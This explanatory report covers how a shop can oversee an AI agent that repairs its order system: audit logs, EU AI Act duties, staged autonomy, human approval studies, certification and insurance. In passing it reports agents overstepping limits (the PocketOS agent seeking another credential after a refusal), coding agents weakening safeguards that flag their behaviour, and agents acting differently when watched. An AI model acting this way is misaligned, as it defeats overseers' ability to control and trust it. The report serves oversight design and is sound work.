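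A bare hash can reveal short or predictable values. Someone who suspects a hash stands for a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches. The shop can prevent this by appending a long random number to each value before hashing it and storing that number separately. It can also keep the customer's text outside the chain and put only the hash in the chain. When a customer asks the shop to erase their data, it can then delete the text and the random number without breaking the chain, but it can no longer show what the agent read.

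### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the first date from August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

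Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for companies that provide the systems, subject to data protection law.

These duties depend on what an agent is for, not how much access it has. The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The shop agent, which only repairs an order system, would probably fall outside them even if it could delete every order. If it also decided which customers could pay in instalments, it might count as assessing credit.

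For infrastructure and products, much depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The July amendment on EUR-Lex excludes systems used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as efficiency or automation, but includes any whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that restarts a water company's billing system would probably not count as a safety component, but one that restarts its pumps might.

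Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, and it doesn't mention hash chains or outside copies. A company might therefore comply even if it could easily alter its logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight. For example, a log might show that an engineer approved a deletion but not what the engineer could see at the time. This is an academic argument, and courts and regulators may read Article 12 less strictly.

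### The value of audit

An audit trail can't stop a fast deletion. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and half of the trials in the database study ended within 11 seconds. Even an engineer who watched the log continuously would usually be too late. Audits may deter employees, who can lose their jobs, but an owner shouldn't assume they deter an agent. Audits are more likely to influence the people who configure the agent and approve its actions.

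Records are more useful when damage builds slowly. If the agent's change to the connection limit cuts off the warehouse system, a daily comparison of recorded changes with missing orders could reveal the problem before a week's orders are affected. Engineers can then restore the old limit from the record.

After an incident, a good record lets the shop correct the actual cause instead of the most obvious one. It can also help settle who is liable and support an insurance claim. Liability also gives the shop a reason to log less, because a complete log might prove that its own engineer approved the harmful step. An outside custodian makes such evidence harder to remove later, but the shop still decides what to log.

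The owner can also use the record to decide whether to give the agent more access. A long run of harmless actions is evidence of a low harm rate only if the agent couldn't act without being logged and someone compared the database before and after those actions.

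## Widening an agent's authority in stages

If test results don't justify giving an agent full access, its owner can start it with almost no access and widen that access as the agent's record grows. Engineers already release risky software changes this way. The usual order for an agent is replay of past work, shadow mode, read-only access, proposals that a person approves, unattended reversible actions on a small part of the system, and then wider authority.

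### What the shop learns at each stage

In a replay, the agent works through records of old incidents without connecting to the live system. The shop knows how those incidents ended, so it can quickly mark many of the agent's choices as helpful or harmful. But the records can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If an engineer raised the connection limit during the incident and the agent chooses to restart the payment service instead, nobody knows what the restart would have done. Replay therefore tests the agent's diagnosis and its first change, but little of what comes after.

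In shadow mode, the harness only records what the agent proposes in response to live alerts and logs, while an engineer handles the incident. Because the inputs are real, they include hazards that nobody thought to put into a test, and they give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested. After the agent proposes its first change, however, the alerts and logs show the effects of the engineer's repair instead of the effects the agent's change would have had.

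With read-only access, the agent gets a credential and decides what to look up. The shop learns whether it looks in the right places, whether it opens customer records it doesn't need, and whether its queries slow the checkout.

Once the agent can propose changes for an engineer to approve, the organization can observe how it handles repairs from start to finish. The organization should judge each proposal by its content and result, not by whether the engineer approved it. A proposal that the engineer had to correct before running should count as an error by the agent.

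The next stage borrows from canary releases, in which engineers give a new version of a program to a small share of servers or customers and compare them with the rest. The shop could let its agent restart one of ten checkout servers without asking. If errors rise on that server but not on the other nine, the agent is probably the cause. This comparison doesn't work for changes to the order database, because all ten servers share it.

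Anthropic expanded the use of its automated permission checks for Claude Code in a similar way. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced them in March 2026 as a research preview on one subscription plan. In August, Anthropic made them the default for new sessions on several plans but at first left them optional for business customers so that administrators could review the change.

### A schedule for restarts

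Suppose six of the shop agent's ten daily incidents call for a restart. The table gives a possible schedule for restarts alone. It counts incidents rather than actions. By the 3/n rule, 300 incidents without harm show a harm rate below 1 in 100.

| Stage | Length | Restart incidents | Condition for promotion | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1 week | 300 old ones | No harmful choice | None, as the agent has no access yet |
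| Shadow mode | 50 days | 300 | No harmful proposal | A kind of mistake that the replay missed |
| Read-only access | 25 days | 150 | No leak and no query that slows the checkout | Reading data the task doesn't need |
| Proposals | 50 days | 300 | No harmful proposal, and engineers catch planted errors | An attempt to avoid approval |
| Unattended on 1 of 10 servers | 50 days | 30 | No harmful restart, and error rates match the other servers | A harmful restart |
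| Unattended on half the servers | 100 days | 300 | No harmful restart | A harmful restart, or one that nobody noticed for hours |
| Unattended on all servers | Continuing | 6 a day | Not applicable | The same |

The agent would reach the last row after about nine months. Thirty incidents on one server show only that the harm rate is below 1 in 10, so that stage is mainly a way to discover serious problems while they can do little damage. Giving the agent a small share of the servers limits the damage from each mistake but also slows the collection of evidence.

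Requiring a perfect record would often hold back a good agent. One that causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 incidents has only a 41% chance of completing the three live stages of 300 incidents each without a failure. The shop should therefore decide in advance what happens after a minor failure, such as a needless restart. If the shop leaves the agent unchanged, it could extend the stage to 470 incidents, which would support the same 1 in 100 claim despite the one failure. At six incidents a day, the extension takes about 28 days.

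Demotion should be faster than promotion, and ideally automatic. Claude Code has a simple version of this. If the automated check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the agent has to ask a person to approve its actions again.

How much authority the agent loses after a failure should depend on what the failure suggests about its behavior in other tasks. If the agent restarts the wrong server, the shop has reason to stop letting it restart servers unattended. If the agent searches for another credential after a refusal, as the PocketOS agent did, it might do so during any task, so the shop should return it to read-only access for everything.

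The agent must not be able to change its own stage. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The shop also needs an engineer who can take over if it demotes the agent during an outage. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, similarly points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous if the robot is balancing or carrying a load.

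### How carefully people approve

The middle stages of this schedule depend on engineers reading what they approve. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests, and by August the figure was 97%. These users may still be careful, because most requests are probably harmless. Measuring their attention requires including some requests that a careful person would reject.

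Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous permission request during a coding session. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer at the shop. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it wanted to replace manual approval with its automated check. But these objections apply equally to the start and end of a session, so they don't explain why attention fell. If the shop agent asked for approval of all 200 daily actions, an engineer would reach the 50th request in about six hours.

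Adding a review by an inattentive person after the automated check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 of the same commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of those.

Data from real use point in the same direction, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm, and because users chose which mode to work in, the two groups may have been doing different work.

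People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In its February study, Anthropic found that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Some supervise less, since a quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission requests switched off. Watching can work when mistakes develop slowly, but people can't step in soon enough when the damage takes seconds.

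### When approvers adopt the agent's view

Even an attentive engineer may not provide an independent check. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experts in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

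On the analytical decisions, the experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

An engineer who asks the shop agent why the checkout is failing may also readily approve the repair it suggests. The engineer's written reason for approving might look like a second opinion but mostly repeat the agent's. Forming a view beforehand might help, but it wouldn't always prevent this. Experts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

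Both options in the trial were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The agent also reduced the share of analyses with serious flaws from 55% to 6%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The trial therefore gives reason to doubt that approval is independent, but it doesn't justify stopping engineers from using the agent's diagnosis.

People can also trust AI too little. In an older experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The researchers concluded that hospitals should usually assign a case either to a person or to AI, rather than to a person assisted by AI. An operator can't assume that an agent and an engineer together will do better than either alone.

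The shop can measure how well its engineers catch dangerous proposals by planting some among the agent's real ones, with the harness set to discard them even if someone approves them. If the engineers reject 60 in a row, they probably miss fewer than 5% of dangers of that kind. At one planted proposal a day, this takes two months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish measures of how well they oversee their agents' actions. The percentage of planted proposals that reviewers catch would be more informative than a count of approvals.

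### Approving only the decisions that matter

When an agent asks for approval only for consequential actions, people have more time to review each request, but a dangerous action can go unreviewed if the organization has classified it as routine.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. However, users often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch.

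*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides some evidence for directing people's attention. The randomised trial, run at Microsoft, tested an agent that ranks suspicious emails for security analysts and explains its verdicts. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The evidence is limited because Microsoft sells the agent and because sorting emails is easier to undo than changing a database. Analysts who don't reach the bottom of the queue will also miss any real attacks the agent wrongly ranks there.

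Waiting for approval also causes delays. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic's workforce, in which interactive Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Fortin writes for a company that sells tools for managing agents, but delays matter to the shop too. If the checkout is down and an engineer takes 20 minutes to answer, the shop loses 20 orders at its usual rate of 60 an hour.

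The shop could let the agent read permitted logs and restart servers within its current stage, but require it to ask before doing anything irreversible. If 0.8% of its actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, it would make fewer than two requests a day instead of 200. The checking layer should determine which actions need approval, because an agent that has misunderstood a command may describe it as harmless.

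Each request should state what the action would change, such as "deletes 212 rows from the orders table", and whether the shop can undo it. The approver also has to know the system. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people mostly decided what to build while the agent decided how, and that experts in the subject succeeded more often. The rules also have to apply to everyone who uses the agent. Before the AWS outage, broad permissions may have let an engineer bypass the usual approvals.

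### Authority by type of task

An agent can be good at one task and poor at another that looks similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that, from August to mid-October, the company's own coding agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. The average of the two, 52%, would be a poor estimate of the success rate on either task.

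These figures measure success, not harm, and a failed attempt at writing code may do no damage if someone tests the code before release. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. But the gap is large enough to show why an agent shouldn't be allowed to change the code on the basis of a good record at monitoring.

The shop can use the cost of a mistake to decide how long a record each task needs. After T years without a harmful incident, the 3/n rule limits the rate to about 3/T harmful incidents a year. If each one loses L orders and the shop will accept a loss of B orders a year, then:

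3L/T ≤ B

T ≥ 3L/B

How often the task comes up makes no difference, because a frequent task provides evidence faster but also gives the agent more chances to fail. If the shop accepts a loss of up to 50 orders a year from each type of task, the results might be:

| Type of task | Orders lost in a harmful incident | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a server | 2 | 44 days |
| Change a configuration setting | 30 | 1.8 years |
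| Repair data with a database statement | 125 | 7.5 years |

The quickest way to shorten these times is to reduce the damage each mistake does. Suppose a script restores the old setting after five minutes unless the checkout has recovered. A bad configuration change would then lose about 5 orders instead of 30, and the agent would need a clean record of about 110 days instead of 1.8 years. The script would need its own tests, because the calculation assumes that it works.

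Database repairs are different because no practical track record would be long enough to justify widening the agent's authority over them. If they come up only once every week or two, the shop can keep a person in charge of them without much extra work.

The types must be narrow enough to separate very different risks. "Change configuration" could mean raising a connection limit or switching off the fraud check, and a year of harmless changes to the limit is no evidence that the agent can be trusted with the fraud check. But if the shop makes every setting its own type, the agent will never build up a useful record for most of them. The shop could instead group settings by the worst effect that changing them could have.

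### Levels of autonomy and official schemes

Several published schemes divide autonomy into levels. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, whatever its capability. The shop might therefore have its engineers observe restarts, approve configuration changes and work with the agent on database repairs, even though the same model handles all three tasks.

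The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes levels from T0 to T5 that grade how well evidence and controls support a claim about a particular robot in particular conditions, rather than how autonomous the robot is. The levels are meant for comparison and planning, not certification. An agent can rank high on autonomy and low on evidence, which is the combination an owner should worry about. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, likewise recommends asking which level a task deserves and what verification would justify it.

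Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to choose suitable uses, limit agents' autonomy and access in advance, and define important checkpoints where a person must approve an action. The framework supports the general approach, but the shop would still have to choose its own thresholds for promoting or demoting an agent.

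### New models, prompts and tools

An agent's model may be replaced before it completes the nine-month schedule for restarts. Comparisons between products also go out of date quickly. Anthropic tested OpenAI's automated permission check in July 2026, but OpenAI had released a new version by the time Anthropic published the results in August.

A change doesn't erase the whole record, because some of the evidence concerns the shop's systems and staff.

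| Change | Evidence that remains useful | What the shop should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Limits on the credential, recovery tests, hazards found, engineers' catch rate | Replay, hazard tests and shadow mode for every task |
| New prompt | The same | Replay and hazard tests, then shadow mode if the agent's choices change |
| New tool | Records from tasks in which the agent can't call the tool | Permission tests, then proposals for every task that can use it |
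| Wider permissions | The agent's record with its old permissions | Recovery tests and hazard tests, then proposals for the newly allowed actions |

The shop can save time by running the new model in shadow mode while the old one keeps working. If both choose the same first action in 280 of 300 incidents, the shop already knows how those 280 actions turned out, so engineers can concentrate on the other 20. The new model might still handle later steps differently, so it should go through the proposal stage, perhaps for less time than the first model did, before working alone.

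An old record can also understate what a newer model can do. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. If the shop had barred an older model from making configuration changes because it performed badly, a newer model would deserve a new trial.

Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem. A device manufacturer in the United States often needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change before it can sell the changed device. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes in advance. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the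 manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

The shop could write a similar plan. It might allow a new version from the same vendor to take over restarts after 300 replayed incidents, 300 hazard tests, 50 days in shadow mode and a month of proposals, all without a harmful choice. A model from another vendor, or one with a new tool, would fall outside the plan and need a new decision from the system's owner.

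The comparison has limits. A device maker usually knows what it intends to change, but the shop may learn only that its vendor has released a better model, so its plan can specify the tests but not the change. The FDA also reviews the device maker's plan, while nobody outside the shop will review the shop's plan unless the shop arranges it. Writing the plan before the upgrade still helps, because criteria set in advance are harder to relax when everyone is eager to use the new model.

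### Whether easy work predicts dangerous work

Critics of staged authority can argue that an agent's good conduct on easy, supervised work predicts little about its conduct on rare, high-stakes work. For example, an agent that restarts servers correctly for a year has shown almost nothing about how it would repair a damaged orders table.

Supervision can also make an agent look more capable than it is. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successes on tasks worth four to eight hours of human work had needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If the shop counted these as the agent's successes, it would promote the agent partly for work the shop's engineers did. An agent might also act differently when its instructions mention that someone will review its proposals.

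The shop can deal with the effects of supervision fairly well. It can count every correction as a failure and give the agent the same instructions in the proposal and unattended stages, while the harness holds actions for approval when necessary. The agent would then have fewer clues about whether anyone was watching, though a long delay before an action runs could still reveal that someone was.

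Rare dangers are harder to deal with, but ordinary work reveals some of their causes because harm depends heavily on hazards in the system. For example, a test script connected to the live database is just as dangerous during routine work. Engineers may discover the connection when an agent in shadow mode proposes running the script, and they can then remove it before the agent has permission to run the script.

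Staged authority doesn't have to use an agent's performance on easy work to predict how it will handle dangerous work, and this is the best reply to the critics. The shop promotes the agent for one type of task at a time, uses hazard tests for situations that rarely occur, and limits the damage so that the first unattended mistakes are tolerable. For restarts, these measures are a reasonable basis for letting the agent work alone.

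The objection still holds for actions that are both rare and irreversible. A clean record can't justify letting the agent delete customers' data unattended, because the shop would need years of evidence and even one failure would be unacceptable. The shop should require careful human approval for those actions, or redesign the system so that the agent never needs to take them.

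## Certification, independent audit and insurance

Under a staged plan, the shop collects and judges the evidence about its own agent, and it benefits if it decides to grant the agent more access. Customers and insurers can't see most of that evidence and have some reason to doubt the shop's judgment, so they may ask for a certificate, an outside audit or an insurance policy.

### What a certificate asserts

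A certificate is a statement that a named party checked a named object against named criteria at a given time. Vendors often omit these details. One that calls itself "SOC 2 compliant" hasn't told buyers who checked its systems, which ones they examined, or when.

| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Who sets the criteria | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | The controls of a company that provides services to others | AICPA, the US accountants' institute | One date or a period of months |
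| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | A company's system for managing AI | The standards organisations ISO and IEC | Three years, with yearly checks |
| AIUC-1 | An audit firm and AIUC, a startup | A particular AI agent | AIUC | A yearly audit, with tests every quarter |

For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines whether a company's controls are well designed and work in practice. The controls may concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. If the shop requires engineers to review the agent's permissions every quarter, the accountant might ask for records of those reviews. This check is useful, but the accountant wouldn't test how the agent handles a failing checkout.

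ISO/IEC 42001 covers the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to govern its AI, so it addresses the agent's behaviour even less directly. A company whose agent occasionally deletes orders could still earn the certificate if it had assessed the risk, put someone in charge of it and followed its own procedures.

Outside accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers in the ISO scheme. *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, from the American accreditation body ANAB, lists the standards that certifiers must meet to be accredited by ANAB. One of them, ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, as EVS's *Auditing AI management systems* explains.

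### Warnings about "fast and easy" reports

An audit provides little assurance if the auditor rushes it. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy reported that dozens of companies were selling software for preparing SOC reports, and that some promised results within weeks or even hours. Accountants welcome tools that collect evidence automatically, but they are concerned that the sellers also refer clients to accounting firms and may pressure those firms to finish quickly and find little wrong.

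Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, described template reports that differ only in the client's logo. A rushed accountant may also accept the client's word when a proper test is needed. Critics such as O'Brien compete with the cheap providers, so they have an interest in the dispute. The software companies reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible.

The AICPA planned to start contacting the peer reviewers of SOC 2 firms in June and to send them guidance early in each review, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that accountants risk their independence if an arrangement with a software company limits their control over scope, timing or evidence. In December, accountants were still commenting on proposed updates to the framework they use to evaluate information-system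 controls, Journal of Accountancy reports.

A buyer can protect itself by reading the whole SOC 2 report. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. It contains an accountant's opinion on the system described in it, so the buyer should check that the description includes the agent and that the tests fit the risks.

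### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 is an attempt to certify agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes six domains:

| Domain | What assessors look for |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Access controls and protection against leaks |
| Security | Resistance to attacks such as prompt injection |
| Safety | Testing, monitoring and human review of harmful outputs |
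| Reliability | Safeguards against invented answers and unauthorised tool calls |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes and plans for failures |
| Society | Protection against misuse, such as cyberattacks |

A company usually takes four to eight weeks to go through the process:

1. The company chooses which agent to certify and defines the scope.
2. AIUC compares the company's documents and safeguards with the standard and helps it fill the gaps.
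3. AIUC runs adversarial tests, which try to provoke leaks, unsafe tool calls and other failures.
4. An outside firm audits the company's controls and the rest of the evidence.
5. The auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate, as Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains.
6. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns each year.

D004, the standard's mandatory control on tool calls, is close to what the shop needs. According to the copy in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, outside experts must test at least every three months whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope.

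In July 2026, AIUC filed its *Response to Consultation* with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The filing applies the standard to an agent that might issue unauthorised refunds. The company being assessed would show that its agent can call only approved tools, that rate or transaction limits apply, and that it records every call. Assessors would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplementary control in this example, so certification doesn't guarantee that an agent asks before it acts.

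The certificates so far cover very different products. ElevenLabs' voice agents have one, and Fieldguide's audit agents earned theirs in May 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG (2026) announced in August that its aIQ Capture platform had passed, and BlackLine's financial operations platform followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). None of these products repairs live databases, so the shop would learn little from their certification.

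KPMG's product underwent more than 900 technical tests for risks including invented answers, unsafe content and prompt injection. If a quarter of those tests had targeted tool calls and all 225 had passed, they would show only that attacks on tool calls succeed less than about 1.3% of the time. Adversarial tests may also miss accidents that involve no attacker, which caused most of the documented losses.

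In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's controls and AIUC-1 covers its agent. However, the SOC work could still be rushed, and buyers would still need to check that both parts cover the same system.

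### Who controls the process

The security executive Zeltser (2026) points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC itself accredits the auditors. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February (Schellman, 2026), and Sensiba announced its full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026). Buyers could easily misread an auditor's credentials. For example, BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* mentions the firm's three accreditations, but those are for ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI performs only the controls audit for AIUC-1.

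Vendors also have a lot of influence over their own certification. Each vendor picks its auditor. Zeltser notes that the standard does not define an AI agent. Each vendor can therefore choose what to submit, including which tools and data flows the assessment covers. A vendor could certify an agent that reads logs and then sell the shop a version that also runs database statements.

A bigger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, which were inflated partly because the companies being rated paid the agencies. AIUC might lose customers if it failed too many applicants.

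AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, they present standards, audits and insurance as parts of one system. An insurer also learns from claims which controls failed, which an ordinary auditor rarely does, and could use that knowledge to improve the standard.

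The strength of this incentive depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose, hypothetically, that another insurer carried the risk and collected $1 million in premiums, while AIUC received a fixed commission of 15% and a further 5% only if the policies were profitable. A $10 million claim would cost the insurer $10 million but might cost AIUC only the $50,000 that depended on profit. Buyers should therefore ask who would pay the claims. The founders' argument would be much stronger if AIUC carried most of the risk itself.

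AIUC would also lose future business if its certificates became worthless, so the conflict of interest doesn't prove that its tests are weak. In its filing, the company disclosed its commercial interest and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". Outside accreditation and published failure rates would answer the critics better than the insurance argument does.

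### When certificates attract the wrong applicants

Even an honest certifier can end up certifying an unusually bad group of applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared SiteAdvisor's ratings of websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known company of its kind. SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads, rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites.

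A well-known retailer gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, whereas a dubious site may gain a lot. If the check is lax, the dubious site can also pass. The effect on the certified group is:

odds among certified vendors = odds among all vendors × a × p

If an untrustworthy vendor is a times as likely as a trustworthy one to apply for a certificate, and p times as likely to pass once it has applied, then the ratio of untrustworthy to trustworthy vendors is a × p times as high among certified vendors as among all vendors. A certificate is therefore a good sign only if a × p is less than 1. Edelman's figures imply that a × p is about 2.2.

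Suppose careless vendors are twice as likely as careful ones to seek AIUC-1 certification, and all the careful applicants pass. The process must then reject half of the careless applicants just to make the certificate neutral, meaning that certified vendors are as likely to be careful as vendors in general. Helping applicants fill gaps raises the pass rate, which is harmless if they really fix the problems but not if they mainly write new documents.

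Edelman also found that a stricter seal, BBBOnline, had some value, so the problem isn't inherent in certification. TRUSTe mainly examined privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor tested for other faults. AIUC-1 includes tests of the product itself, which should make it harder for a bad agent to pass. Insurers could eventually settle whether certified agents have fewer incidents by comparing them with uncertified agents that do similar work.

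### Machine-checkable trust certificates

A deployment system could check a certificate automatically before it gives an agent any access. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate for one version of an agent within a defined operational envelope. They write the envelope as:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | Example for the shop agent |
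|---|---|---|
| Π | Permitted actions | Restart services and raise the connection limit |
| Σ | Areas it may work in | The order system, but not payroll |
| Φ | Properties that must always hold | Never delete an order |
| Γ | Regulations that apply | Data protection law |
| Λ | Level of autonomy | Act within limits and ask when unsure |

Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its regulations. The agent then gets a verdict of Approved, Conditional or Rejected. A deployment system could block any version without an approved certificate, so engineers couldn't skip the check.

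Tuan and Sanyal describe a case at a Vietnamese bank where such a gate would matter. An agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly in shadow mode but missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Certifying the language model alone would not have revealed this fault.

The experiment compared ways of writing the scenarios, using 1,800 generated for four industries from United States and Vietnamese rules and checked against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios based on the structured descriptions covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for those based on invented users. The structured descriptions' advantage over simply prompting a model, with or without retrieved documents, was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

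So the case for structured descriptions is weak, and even with them, more than half of the requirements went untested. The comparison also measured how well the scenarios covered the regulations, but it gives no evidence that agents with an Approved verdict cause less harm.

### The insurance market

A shop that suffers a loss may recover little from the company that supplied its model. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the shop paid $1,000 a month, the cap would be $12,000, which equals four hours of lost sales at 60 orders an hour and $50 an order.

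Insurance could cover the remaining risk, but the market is young. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insuring agents would be mainstream within a few years. ElevenLabs was the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC-1, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what the company's voice agents do for customers, which is a very different risk from an agent deleting a database.

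Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from their policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The shop would therefore have to read its existing policies closely, including any cyber cover, before assuming they pay for an agent's mistakes.

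Insurers worry most about many losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses. Insurance relies on few customers having losses at the same time, but a faulty model update could make agents at thousands of companies delete the wrong table on the same night.

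Premiums are also hard to set, because public records show some losses but not how many agents ran without a loss. In its filing, AIUC suggests measuring exposure instead, including the largest transaction an agent can make, how many businesses use the same model, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake. The shop already needs most of these figures to set its own limits on damage.

An insurance policy is some evidence that an insurer examined the risk, but the insurer may have protected itself with a high premium or a low payout limit. A customer who wants to rely on the shop's insurance should ask what it excludes and how much it would pay.

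### Verifiable agent insurance

Claims can be slow, and the evidence often belongs to the party that would have to pay. In October 2026, Hua and colleagues proposed that vendors deposit money behind specific promises about their agents. Suppose the shop's vendor promises that the agent won't purge a payment queue without approval:

1. The vendor records the rule, a $5,000 payout and a $50,000 reserve on a blockchain, where it can't quietly change the promise.
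2. Software in the harness records every tool call and approval. It regularly sends the shop a signed fingerprint of the record so far.
3. If the agent purges the queue without approval, the shop files a claim and posts a bond, which it loses if the claim fails.
4. The vendor has three days to give the trace to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or the trace doesn't match the fingerprints, the shop wins.
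5. The verifier runs the rule on the trace. If the agent broke the promise, the blockchain contract pays the shop automatically.

The rule is a function φ(T; θ), where T is the trace and θ holds settings such as the names of protected queues. The same trace and settings always give the same verdict, so nobody has to judge whether the agent behaved reasonably. The system does not cover promises that need such judgement.

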